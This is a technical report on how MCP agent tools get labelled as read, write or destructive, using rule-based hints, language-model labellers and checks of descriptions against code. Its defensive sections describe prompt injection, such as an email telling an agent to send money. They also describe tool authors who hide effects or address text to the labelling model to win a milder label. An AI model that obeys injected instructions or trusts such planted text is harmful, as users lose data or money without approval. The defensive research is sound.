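A program that turns an OpenAPI document into MCP tools could fill in the hints from the method, with `readOnlyHint` for GET and `destructiveHint` for DELETE. The company StackOne, which connects agents to business software, begins with a declaration instead. As StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) explains, each action declares one or more effects from a list of five: read, search, write, delete and execute. Fixed rules then produce the hints:

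- `readOnlyHint` is true if every effect is a read or a search.
- `destructiveHint` is true if any effect is a delete.
- `openWorldHint` is always true, because every action calls an outside API.
- `idempotentHint` has no rule, because StackOne considers the HTTP method a poor guide once an action involves several steps. An author can set it by hand.

These rules apply MCP's definition of "destructive" consistently, but they can't be more accurate than the declared effects. None of the five effects covers sending something to a person, so an author would probably declare an email tool as a write, and the rules would then set `destructiveHint` to false. StackOne lets authors override any hint, but they have to notice the problem first. The announcement gives no figure for how often the hints are right.

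ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, labels every tool as read-only and non-destructive by default, without using OpenAPI or HTTP methods. According to a comment in the code, this is the default because most of the tools are read-only database queries. The code overrides it for some whole types and categories of tool, such as the one that runs Python code, and an author can override it for a single tool.

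This default is probably right for most of the collection and avoids many needless prompts, but it reverses MCP's pessimistic default. If somebody adds a tool that deletes records and forgets the override, ToolUniverse declares it read-only, and a host can't distinguish that declaration from a deliberate one.

### Three helpdesk operations

Suppose the helpdesk service behind `resolve_ticket` also has an operation for searching tickets and one for deleting them. The first two operations here are constructed for comparison:

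| Operation | Request | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| `searchTickets` | `POST /tickets/search` | Search tickets |
| `deleteTicket` | `DELETE /tickets/{ticket_id}` | Move a ticket to the trash |
| `resolveTicket` | `POST /tickets/{ticket_id}/resolve` | Resolve a ticket |

The rules give these results:

| Operation | Method alone | `classify` function | ChatGPT's default | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
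| `searchTickets` | Undecided | Read | Always ask | Read |
| `deleteTicket` | Destructive | Destructive | Always ask | Write |
| `resolveTicket` | Undecided | Undecided | Always ask | Destructive |

The wording of `searchTickets` resolves the ambiguity left by its HTTP method. The function labels `deleteTicket` too severely because it uses only the method and ignores the summary, which mentions a trash from which someone could restore the ticket. ChatGPT's default is right about `resolveTicket`, but only because it asks for confirmation on every operation except GET.

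The rest of the entry for `resolveTicket` doesn't help. Its only response is 200, which fits any class, and it lists no scopes, callbacks or extensions. The request body contains a string called `note`, with no indication of who will read it. Adding "resolve" to a list of words that indicate a write would mislabel the operation, though the choice seems reasonable because a support worker can reopen a resolved ticket. An author using StackOne's effects might well make the same mistake and choose "write" for the same reason. Both labels would agree with the tool's existing annotations.

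If the helpdesk's developers had written "Resolve a ticket and notify the customer", the function would have matched the word "notify" and returned the right class. Even without those words, a language model or a person who knows helpdesk software might guess that the operation sends an email, but a rule can only match what the developers wrote.

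## Language models that assign labels to tools

To get a label from a language model, someone gives it evidence about the tool, definitions of the classes and a format for the answer. This constructed prompt asks for the class of `resolve_ticket`, with definitions adapted from Kovalenko and Redchych:

```text
What is the worst effect that a call to this tool can have?

pure         It computes a result from its inputs alone.
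read         It looks at stored data without changing it.
write        It changes something that a person can correct later.
destructive  Nobody can take the change back: it removes data,
             reaches other people or moves money.
unsure       The evidence does not settle the class.

Name: resolve_ticket
Description: Mark a support ticket as resolved
Inputs: ticket_id (string), note (string)

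List the evidence for your answer, then give the class.
```

A language model can label tools from the information every host receives automatically, so labeling thousands of them costs little. If the code is available, the prompt can include it, or the model can search the repository itself. The prompt can also include a particular call and the conversation that led to it, but the resulting label applies only to that call.

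An "unsure" option gives the model an alternative to guessing. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi included one in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), where a model classified the code of whole applications rather than individual tools. Excluding "unsure" answers, 98.3% of the model's answers were correct on 50 applications that they had classified by hand. Of all 1,723 applications, 529 had at least one "unsure" answer. A host could treat tools labelled "unsure" as destructive until a person has looked at them.

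### AgentArmor's questions about each parameter

Instead of asking for a class directly, a labelling system can ask several smaller questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, describe a defence against *prompt injection*, an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions to the agent. The defence needs a registry of what each tool does with its data. Writing the registry by hand takes a lot of work and invites mistakes, so AgentArmor generates entries from the tools' descriptions in four steps:

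1. It lists the parameters, with their types and descriptions, and notes which ones are required.
2. It decides whether each parameter is direct data, such as the text of a message, or a reference to data, such as a file path. For a reference, it also decides whether the tool reads or writes the data.
3. It works out which parameters the returned value depends on.
4. It assesses the risk of the whole tool, based on whether the tool is local or remote, whether it reads or writes, whether it could leak data and whether it could do something dangerous.

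For `resolve_ticket`, the description and input schema suggest these answers:

| Part of the tool | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| `ticket_id` | A reference to a ticket, which the tool writes |
| `note` | Direct data |
| Returned value | Probably depends on `ticket_id` |
| Whole tool | Writes data, and might send the note elsewhere |

AgentArmor turns its answers into two labels, each with three levels. *Confidentiality* limits who may read the data, and *integrity* limits which data may influence it. By default, a tool's parameters have high integrity and its results have low integrity. In one example, a user asks an agent to find Alex's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send Alex ten dollars. The recipient and the amount would come from a low-integrity email, so AgentArmor blocks the payment.

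These labels concern where data may go, and none of the four steps determines whether a person could undo the tool's effect. Step 2 can separate reads from writes, which is useful for assigning consequence classes, but a host would need a further question to separate writes from destructive acts.

AgentArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 41% to 3% on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. These figures measure the whole defence, so they don't show how many labels were correct. AgentArmor also relies on tools behaving as specified, so an incomplete description leads to an incomplete entry.

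When an agent encounters a tool that has no entry, AgentArmor can have a language model label the tool from its description while the agent is running. This would suit a host whose users add servers at any time, but a person can't check the label before the first call.

### Labelling 12,230 tools from their descriptions

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. To find tools an attacker could combine to steal private data, they looked for three capabilities: fetching text from outside sources, reading private data, and sending text to an outside destination. A tool could have several of these or none.

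The model received the descriptions and input schemas of all of a server's tools together. This can reveal things that a single description leaves out. For example, if the helpdesk server also had a tool called `resolve_ticket_silently`, the model could infer that the ordinary `resolve_ticket` notifies somebody. For each tool, the model produced a summary of the description, its reasoning and the capabilities it had identified. Three reviewers then checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. Measured against their decisions, the model did well:

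| Capability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches outside text | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Reads private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Sends text outside | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

The model rarely missed a capability and more often reported one that the reviewers rejected, which is the safer kind of error for approval.

The reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning while they decided and spent only about ten seconds on most tools, so they may have accepted some plausible mistakes. They also judged the tools from the same descriptions as the model. A recall of 98% means the model found nearly everything the reviewers could identify in the text, but the tools may have had other capabilities that the text didn't mention.

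Zhao and colleagues then ran the tools the model had flagged and confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 of 5,666 (19%). This percentage doesn't measure the labels' precision, because about 30% of the servers needed credentials that were hard to obtain, and others needed databases or desktop programs. It also can't be used to correct the recall figure, because they didn't run the tools the model hadn't flagged.

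*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) also compares a model's judgements with those of people who saw only the tools' metadata. The model and the people agreed on 83.6% of risk labels on average. This shows that the labels were plausible readings of the metadata, but the tools' code could still contradict a label they agreed on.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 177,436 tools based on their text. The labels were perception for tools that access data, reasoning for tools that analyse it, and action for tools that change something outside the agent. Fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. These labels can help a host recognise tools that read data, but they don't show which actions a person can undo, because the action label covers both editing a file and sending an email.

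Stein also estimated the stakes of an agent's tool use from a survey that asked workers about the consequences of decisions in their occupations. A tool's score therefore depends on the occupation it supports, so a harmless lookup for bankers could score higher than a tool that permanently deletes a teacher's files.

### Two models with access to the code

Yao and colleagues gave their models much better evidence: the code that registers each tool, its helper functions and access to the rest of the repository. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each labelled 366 tools without seeing the other's labels. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases.

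How impressive this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. The statistic κ (kappa) adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In the final labels, 269 of the 366 tools (73.5%) were destructive. Two labellers who each called a random 73.5% of the tools destructive would agree on about 0.735² + 0.265² = 61% of them. With 89% actual agreement, κ is (0.89 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.72, close to the 0.70 that Yao and colleagues report. If only 5% of the tools were destructive, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and the same 89% would give a κ below zero. Agreement percentages from different collections of tools therefore can't be compared directly.

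A high κ between two models doesn't prove they are right, because both may make the same mistakes. Where the first two models disagreed, a third, Claude Opus 5.5, read the code and chose the final label. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and settled each label by discussion. The models also labelled the kind of confirmation the server requires before it acts, with options ranging from no confirmation to refusing to act without a person's approval.

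| Comparison | Destructive or not | Kind of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| First model and second model | 89% (κ = 0.70) | 95% (κ = 0.93) |
| Final labels and human consensus | 51 of 56 (κ = 0.75) | 58 of 60 (κ = 0.96) |
| Models and known answers | Not tested | All 54 correct |

The first row measures how much the label depends on the choice of model, and the second measures how well the labels match human judgement. For the third row, Yao and colleagues edited the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools, left another four unchanged and wrote 30 small servers of their own. Both models identified the kind of confirmation correctly every time. This shows they could follow the code, even when an important step was in a helper function, but the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise a destructive effect.

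The 51 out of 56 excludes four tools that the people weren't sure about. In all five disagreements, the final label was "destructive", but the people considered the action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting for such cases would remove about 12% of the tools they had counted as destructive.

The sample does not show that these models make mistakes only on the cautious side. It contained 48 tools with the label "destructive" and only 12 without it, so there were few chances to find a tool with too mild a label. Finding no errors among 12 tools is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. A host that wants to let tools run unattended would need a much larger check of the tools that the models consider harmless.

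### What a rule-based extractor missed

The 366 tools came from a simpler program, which searched the code of 1,000 repositories for tools and flagged those that might be destructive. It flagged a tool for any of these reasons:

- Its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send" and didn't begin with one such as "get" or "list".
- Its annotations declared it destructive and not read-only.
- Its description stated that the action was permanent or that nobody could undo it.
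- Its code asked for confirmation.

To find out what this program missed, Yao and colleagues compared its results with the 319 destructive tools in the 40 repositories that they had listed in full. Both models had drawn up the lists and labelled the tools, with the same process for settling disagreements:

| Result | Destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Found and flagged | 54 |
| Found but not flagged | 134 |
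| Never found | 131 |

The rules therefore left 265 of the 319 tools (83%) unflagged. The program failed to find 131 of these, and it found the other 134 but did not flag them. It flagged only 29% of the 188 destructive tools it found. Some of the 265 may be reversible, since the models tended to over-label, but far too few to explain the program's poor performance.

Finding tools is hard because programmers declare them in many ways. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identifies 56 patterns across seven programming languages. Yao and colleagues report that the missing tools often came from framework wrappers or from tables that the server turns into tools when it starts. A host can avoid this difficulty by requesting the list of tools from the running server, but it still has to find the code behind each one.

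The rules for flagging failed partly because tool authors rarely provide the clues the rules depend on, such as destructive annotations, which Trofimov and Novikov rarely found on remote servers. But 60 of the 265 unflagged tools did have a destructive annotation. A program that searches for the literal text may miss an annotation that is set through a shared constant or a lookup table.

`resolve_ticket` would also have passed this filter. Its name contains no verb that suggests destruction, its annotations mark it as non-destructive, its description mentions no permanent effects and its code has no confirmation step. A host that used such a filter to choose which tools to send to a model for examination would never send this one.

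### Rating individual calls

A model can also label each tool call in context. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls by agents that used the company's models. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and labeled whether the action was reversible. It classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

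That is far below the share of destructive tools that Yao and colleagues found, but it is a share of calls, not of tools. An agent may read dozens of files before it sends one email, and a tool that can delete records may be used mostly to update them. Many tools could therefore need a destructive label even if only a small share of calls are irreversible.

The context of a call can reveal effects that the tool's definition omits. If an agent called `resolve_ticket` with the note "Hi Anna, your refund is on its way", the wording would suggest that a customer was going to read it, and a host could use this evidence to stop the call before the note was sent. But the same tool would look safer if the note read "duplicate of 4711", even though the helpdesk would email that to the customer too.

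Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of defining each level of its risk scale, so that the ratings could reflect considerations nobody had anticipated. It treats the scores as useful mainly for comparison. Retrieving patients' medical records received an average score of 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously received 2.2. On EffectWorld's scale, the first is a read and the second is destructive, so a host couldn't convert the risk scores into consequence classes. Both scores may still be sensible as ratings of risk, especially since Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

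The company validated the ratings against internal data where it could, but it could not inspect the underlying calls by hand because of privacy rules. It found a bias in a related rating, in which Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when nobody was involved.

### Four sources of error

Wrong labels can come from missing information, vague classes, the wording of the prompt or guesses based on a tool's name. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which one led to a mistake.

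Better models won't help much when the evidence is incomplete, but code can fill some of the gaps. A model given only the description of the earlier tool for archiving orders would probably label it a write, while one given the code could find that the tool sometimes deletes orders. The studies above don't show how much difference code makes in general, because they used different tools and different classes. A fair test would have the same model label the same tools with and without the code, and compare both sets of labels with the tools' independently confirmed effects.

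Missing information can also make the results of these checks look better than they should. If `resolve_ticket` had been in the sample from Yao and colleagues, the people and the models would all have lacked the helpdesk's code. They might well have agreed that the tool wasn't destructive, and the check would then have counted a wrong label as correct.

Vague definitions cause disagreement even when the evidence is complete. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi asked about concrete facts, such as whether an application keeps its configuration in a file or a database. Deciding whether a tool belongs in Stein's "general-purpose" class takes more judgement. People agreed with the model on this class only 72% of the time (κ = 0.3), compared with 81% (κ = 0.7) for perception, reasoning and action.

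The definition that Yao and colleagues gave their models may have contributed to the over-labelling. It lists actions such as deleting, overwriting, sending and paying, and adds in brackets that the effect should be hard to undo. Renaming a project overwrites its old name, so a model that follows the list would label it destructive, even though a person who considers the definition's purpose would not. People have trouble with this boundary too, as Kovalenko and Redchych found when they saw that the hand-written labels in their earlier work classed `mv`, the command that moves files, as destructive. A prompt could reduce such errors by giving examples on both sides of the boundary and asking the model who could reverse the change, and how.

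*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that models rely too much on a description when prompted to verify it, but give too much weight to suspicious code when prompted to find inconsistencies. "Is this tool safe to run unattended?" and "Could this tool cause lasting harm?" may therefore produce different labels for the same tool. A host could prompt the model with both questions and label the tool "unsure" if the answers conflict.

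The wording of a tool's name or description can make a model label the tool as more or less dangerous than it is. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for classifying threats to MCP servers, warns that its model may flag legitimate security-testing tools as malicious because their descriptions use aggressive language. A mild name can make a destructive tool look harmless, as "archive" might for the tool that deletes orders. To test for this, someone can replace only the tool's name with a neutral one, such as `tool_17`, and ask the model to label it again. If the label changes, the model was relying on the name.

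### The label that resolve_ticket invites

The description "Mark a support ticket as resolved" suggests the label "write", because it mentions only a change of status, which is reversible. The input schema also includes a note, which somebody will presumably read, but it could be an internal note of the kind that many helpdesks show only to staff. A careful reader with this evidence would choose the same wrong class as the tool's author.

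The code would also show a model that the note goes to a helpdesk service in a POST request. If the model has learned that such services often email customers when a ticket is resolved, it could suggest "destructive" even though nothing in the repository mentions email. Using information from outside the code is an advantage over the earlier methods, but this information is about helpdesks in general, so it can't show whether this account sends the email.

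A more useful answer would be "unsure", with an explanation that the class depends on whether the helpdesk emails the note to the customer. The host could then ask for approval before every call until the helpdesk's administrator answered that question.

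## Descriptions and documentation that misstate behaviour

A safety label inferred from a tool's description is only as accurate as the description. Padilla cites a study in which Li and Gao sorted 67,057 registry entries into safety categories by matching patterns in the tools' definitions. Different patterns could not have corrected a wrong definition. One real tool, for example, has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the PDF to an external service. Even a careful reader of the description would conclude that the file stays on the user's machine.

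Shi, Zhang and colleagues give this example in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, which measures how often a tool's description and code disagree. Their definition of inconsistency covers honest mistakes as well as deception.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

The text of a tool includes its name and input schema as well as its description. If Φ stands for the tool's functionality and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, the tool has a *description–code inconsistency* when

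$$(\Phi_{\text{claimed}} \neq \Phi_{\text{actual}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{actual}} \not\subseteq \Psi_{\text{claimed}})$$

A tool must have all the functionality its description states and no other, but its effects only have to be among those the description discloses. A description that warns of a deletion that never happens meets the requirement on effects, although a label based on it would be too severe.

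The first condition covers four types of inconsistency and the second covers three. Unless the table gives another description, the tool in each example has the description "Search local files by name":

| Type | What the code does | Likely error in a label read from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Also searches cloud storage | Too mild, if the extra function is more severe |
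| Overclaimed functionality | Searches only local files, though the description promises cloud files too | Too severe, or too mild if the missing feature is a safeguard |
| Misclaimed functionality | Deletes the file | Either direction |
| Ambiguous functionality | Searches files, but the description is "Process local files" | No clear label |
| Resource overconsumption | Indexes the whole disk first | None, unless the work leaves files behind |
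| State mutation | Gives every user full access to the folder | Too mild |
| Data leakage | Uploads the search term | Too mild |

The last column is an interpretation, because the study doesn't assign consequence classes. Overclaiming is most dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one trading tool prompted the user to approve each order, but its code submitted the order immediately. A host that relied on this description and skipped its own approval prompt would let the agent trade without approval.

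### How DCIChecker compares text with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built a detector, DCIChecker, for servers written in Python. It works in four steps:

1. It finds each tool and its description by looking for four common ways of registering a tool.
2. It collects the tool's main function, the project's own helper functions down to a call depth of three, and a list of sensitive library calls, such as web requests and file deletions, with their arguments where it can determine them.
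3. It gives the text and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two separate prompts. The direct prompt asks whether they are consistent, and the reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a reason and, for a mismatch, its type.
4. If the two answers differ, even only about the type, a third prompt asks the model to examine the code and both reasons and decide. It also asks whether the alleged mismatch is significant or trivial.

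Stopping at three levels misses little of a project's own code. Of 9,975 tools whose calls the researchers traced, 84.5% needed at most two levels. At the third level, only 4.7% of further calls led to other functions in the project, while 43.3% led to external libraries. DCIChecker doesn't follow calls into those libraries, so it relies on its list of sensitive calls to detect their effects. It also skips some libraries as harmless, including `pickle`, which can run arbitrary code when it loads data from an untrusted source.

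The researchers tested the detector on 560 pairs of text and code, half of which they had made inconsistent with a language model's help, and on 400 real pairs that they labelled by hand:

| Prompts | Constructed pairs: precision | Constructed pairs: recall | Real pairs: precision | Real pairs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 99% | 92% | 96% | 47% |
| Reverse only | 78% | 99% | 79% | 100% |
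| Both, with arbitration | 99% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

With the direct prompt alone, the model missed more than half of the real mismatches even though it had the code. With the reverse prompt, it found them all but raised many false alarms. The two prompts produced conflicting answers on 38% of the real pairs, so a large share of the results depended on the third prompt.

### Correcting the recall figure

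The real pairs weren't a random sample of tools, because Shi, Zhang and colleagues took 200 pairs that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. In the full collection, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 17,030 pairs, so each passed pair in the sample represents about eight times as many tools as each flagged pair.

The researchers found eight false alarms among the 200 flagged pairs and five missed mismatches among the 200 passed ones. If these rates hold for the full collection, about 96% of the 1,907 flagged pairs are real mismatches, and the detector missed about 2.5% of the other 15,123:

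$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{0.96 \times 1{,}907}{0.96 \times 1{,}907 + 0.025 \times 15{,}123} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{1{,}831 + 378} \approx 83\%$$

This is still good, but it means the detector misses about one mismatch in six instead of one in forty. The estimate is based on only five errors, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 94% from sampling error alone.

The precision of the full method doesn't change, because it depends only on the pairs that method flagged. But the precision of the reverse prompt alone would fall from 79% to below 40% in the full collection, because at least 45 of its 53 false alarms were among the passed pairs, which represent most of the tools. A host that used only this prompt would flag about a third of all tools, most of them wrongly.

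### How common mismatches are

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, and it flagged 1,907 whose descriptions were inconsistent with their code. The flagged tools were 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.2% of those with both a description and code to compare. Adjusting for missed cases and false alarms would raise the 11.2% to about 13%.

Most of these mismatches would not make a label too mild. The most common type was overclaimed functionality, with 35.4% of the cases. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, which is about one in forty of all the tools. But Shi, Zhang and colleagues counted each case only under its main type, so some tools in the other groups also have undeclared effects, including the trading tool that skipped its approval prompt.

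Mismatches also cluster on certain servers. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8.3% accounted for 60% of the cases. A host that finds one false description on a server should therefore trust the server's other descriptions less.

In an earlier study of 10,240 servers, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, compared each server's code with its README and manifest files, which introduce the project to people. Their program, MCPDiff, had a language model list the features in the code and those in the text, and then measured how far the two lists matched:

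| Match between code and text | Servers |
|---|---|
| Complete | 5,303 (51.8%) |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 (34.6%) |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 (10.5%) |
| Less than 40% | 314 (3.1%) |

The last two groups make up the roughly 13% that the researchers consider substantially mismatched. In one case, the documentation for a "read-only" GitHub integration omitted a function that changes user information. In another, the documentation for a server for a stockbroker's API omitted the functions for submitting and cancelling orders.

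An omission from a README may not mislead the host, though. If the stockbroker's server offers a tool named `submit_order`, the host and the model still receive that name, and most labellers would recognise the tool as serious. The omission mainly misleads a person who reads the README to decide whether to install the server. The 13% therefore can't be used as an error rate for labels. MCPDiff also ignores features that the text claims but the code lacks, so it can't detect when a promised approval prompt is missing. When Shi, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, it found 90 of their 197 real mismatches.

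Tool descriptions are often wrong about details too. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 of the 10,831 servers it examined (32%). Such an error can change a label if, for example, a parameter that permanently deletes a file is described as only hiding it.

### Comments and API documentation

Programmers had trouble with inaccurate documentation long before agents existed. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) treated comments in source code as a second, partly independent account of what the program should do. Their program extracted rules, such as that a caller must hold a certain lock, from comments in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, and checked the code against them. They report 60 mismatches from 1,832 rules, and judged the code wrong in 33 and the comment wrong in 27. A programmer has to find out which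 one to correct, but a labeller should follow the code, because that is what the host will run.

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar mismatches in agent skills. It cites iComment and a 2013 study by Zhong and Su as earlier work on comparing text with code, and points out that such studies assume somebody has already identified which text belongs to which code. For agent tools, identifying this is a large part of the work.

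More recently, in *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) checked 1,991 functions from 20 open-source projects in four languages and confirmed that the documentation for 11% of them either contradicted the code or promised something the code didn't do. This is a lower bound, because they checked by hand only the functions that their detector had flagged.

The DocPrism paper calls a third kind of mismatch an *under-promise*, where the code does something that the documentation doesn't mention. Language models that were simply asked to find inconsistencies flagged 82 to 97% of the functions, largely because documentation is always less detailed than code. DocPrism filters out under-promises and flags about 17% of the functions, and 63% of those flags are correct.

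That filter suits programmers, who don't want a warning about every undocumented detail. A labeller can't use it, because it would also hide under-promises that matter, such as a tool sending an email its documentation doesn't mention. A better filter would report only the omitted effects that raise the tool's consequence class, so it would flag an unmentioned deletion but not an unmentioned cache.

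Another reason to test such detectors on real code is that they can be much less accurate there than on a standard test set. Xu, Wahab and colleagues compared DocPrism with C4RLLaMA, a model trained to find inconsistencies. On a standard set, whose inconsistent examples pair documentation from one version of a program with code from another, 83% of C4RLLaMA's reports were correct. Only 8% were correct on functions with the documentation their developers had published.

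Some documentation errors are easy to miss by reading. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a method wrongly documented as case-insensitive, probably because of a copying mistake. CASCADE generates and runs tests automatically, because comparing the documentation with the code without running it would miss the error. A similar test for an agent's tool could check a claim such as "deleted files go to the recycle bin" by deleting a file in a sandbox and trying to restore it.

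### Specifications and running services

An OpenAPI document can be wrong about a web service in the same way. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo (2021), in *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas*, present Schemathesis, which reads a service's specification, generates requests from it and checks whether the replies conform. They ran it on 16 open-source services and found 755 defects in 14 of them:

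| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| A status code that the specification doesn't list | 436 |
| A missing or wrong content type | 152 |
| An internal server error | 111 |
| A reply that doesn't match the specified format | 52 |
| Other | 4 |

Two services account for 500 of the defects, so the total doesn't describe a typical service. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo note that a more permissive specification would resolve some of the defects. Still, most services had at least one.

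Few of these defects would change a label. An unlisted status code rarely indicates what a request changed, though there are exceptions, such as a 201 from a GET operation. Schemathesis can also check a few effects, such as whether an item is gone after a successful DELETE. But its checks use the service's replies, so a service that emailed a customer after every request could pass them all. Sahin and Arcuri's tests of HTTP semantics have the same limitation.

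MCP servers also depart from their protocol's specification. *MCPGuard* (2026) reports on 32 public servers, all of which accepted two kinds of malformed information during the opening exchange. Of the 21 that supported requests for a stored resource, 15 explicitly rejected a malformed identifier, five looked it up and found nothing, and one accepted it. These faults concern how servers check their input, not the effects of their tools, but they suggest that a host shouldn't assume a server follows a rule just because it is in the specification.

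### Authors who want a mild label

An author may also deliberately understate a tool's effects, for example to avoid prompts that would put users off, or to get a harmful action past the user. The author can leave an effect out of the description, which withholds evidence from the model that assigns the label, or write text addressed to that model to try to change how it judges the evidence it has. The two methods therefore need different defences.

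A labeller that sees only a tool's description can't detect an omission, because a tool without the omitted behaviour could have the same description. The description's author can therefore hide behaviour by leaving it out, without knowing anything about the labelling model.

Experiments on related tasks show that models often accept the claims in a tool's text. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code from a tool's result in 58% of trials in one version of the test and 63% in another. It never adopted the code when no message contained it. When the code appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, the model adopted it in none of the trials that could be scored. The experiment tested tool results, not tool descriptions, but both come from the same server.

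Wording also affects which tool a model chooses. When Wang, Li and colleagues offered models several servers with equivalent functions, a server whose descriptions met their quality standard had a 72% chance of being selected, against a baseline of 20%. That result shows the effect of better descriptions rather than dishonest ones, and choosing a tool is a different task from labelling it. The closest measurement for labelling is the 47% recall of DCIChecker's direct prompt. Few of the descriptions in that test were probably written to deceive a labelling model, so deliberate attempts could well cause more errors.

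The most effective defence is to take the label from the code. If the analysis finds an effect, the author gains nothing by omitting it from the description. A language model that reads the code can still be influenced by the author's comments and function names. In MCP's Python library, a tool's description can come from the *docstring*, explanatory text at the start of its function, so a model that receives both the description and the code may read the same claim twice. Static analysis with fixed rules ignores comments and docstrings, and a labeller can remove them before showing the code to a language model.

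If a model reads the description, the prompt should present it as material to be judged, never as instructions. The labelling model also needs no tools, and its answer can be limited to class names and a reason. These measures limit the effect of any text in the description that is addressed to the model, but false claims about the tool can still mislead it.

A host can also let text raise a label but never lower it:

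$$\text{label}(t) = \max\big(L_{\text{code}}(t),\, L_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

Here the first label is the upper limit from the code and the second is the class suggested by the text. The description can raise the tool's label, for example by mentioning that it sends email, but can't lower it. This over-labels some tools, such as those whose descriptions sound more alarming than they are. If the code isn't available, the first label is "destructive", and the host asks for confirmation before every call until it has better evidence than the author's word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that, regardless of the description, hosts keep confirmation prompts for tools that change things and restrict where sensitive data can go.

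These defences apply to the text the host has examined. A description that was accurate when examined may become false after a tool update.

### What the helpdesk's documentation could reveal

DCIChecker would probably pass `resolve_ticket`. The model might flag the undeclared log line, but the arbitration step could reasonably dismiss it as trivial. The description and the code otherwise agree, and neither mentions the email.

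The helpdesk company's documentation may well mention the email to the customer. The company has no reason to hide it, because customers buy helpdesk software partly for such features. Suppose the page on resolving tickets contains this sentence: "The customer receives the resolution note by email unless an administrator has turned off notifications." A labeller who has matched the request to the service's `resolveTicket` operation can look for this page in that operation's documentation and in the general help pages. A language model can then list the operation's effects and quote the sentence that supports each one.

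The supporting sentences are necessary because models can invent effects even when the documentation is clear. Masoudian and colleagues found that a language model could attribute a write to Java's `Stack.contains`, which only checks whether an item is present, and that with a more elaborate prompt the model attributed a deletion to it instead. A person or a simple text search can check whether a quoted sentence is in the documentation.

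The sentence about the email changes the label to "destructive", though it's still uncertain whether this company's administrator has turned notifications off. If the documentation didn't mention an email, the label shouldn't become milder, because the page might be incomplete. A missing warning in the helpdesk's documentation is no better evidence than a missing warning in the tool's description.

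## The cost of labels that are too low or too high

A label that is too low lets a destructive tool's calls run without anyone seeing them, while one that is too high makes the user answer needless prompts. An accuracy score counts either mistake as one error, although the first can destroy a company's data and the second takes a few seconds of the user's time.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 tools, 50 of them destructive. Labeller A calls every tool harmless. Labeller B recognises 48 of the destructive tools but also labels 150 harmless ones as destructive.

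| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive tools missed | 50 | 2 |
| Harmless tools that cause prompts | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 84.8% |

Labeller A gets the better score but is useless. To compare the two properly, a host needs an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though a less probable class were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

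For a host deciding whether to ask about a tool's calls, five quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the tool is destructive.
- *q* is the chance that the user doesn't want a given call.
- *r* is the chance that a person who sees an unwanted call stops it.
- *D* is the damage from an unwanted call to a destructive tool.
- *c* is the cost of one prompt, mostly the user's time.

Running the call without asking has an expected cost of *pqD*. If the host asks, it always pays *c*, and the damage still happens when the person approves an unwanted call, so the expected cost is *c* + *pq*(1 − *r*)*D*. Asking is cheaper when

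$$p\,q\,r\,D > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{q\,r\,D}$$

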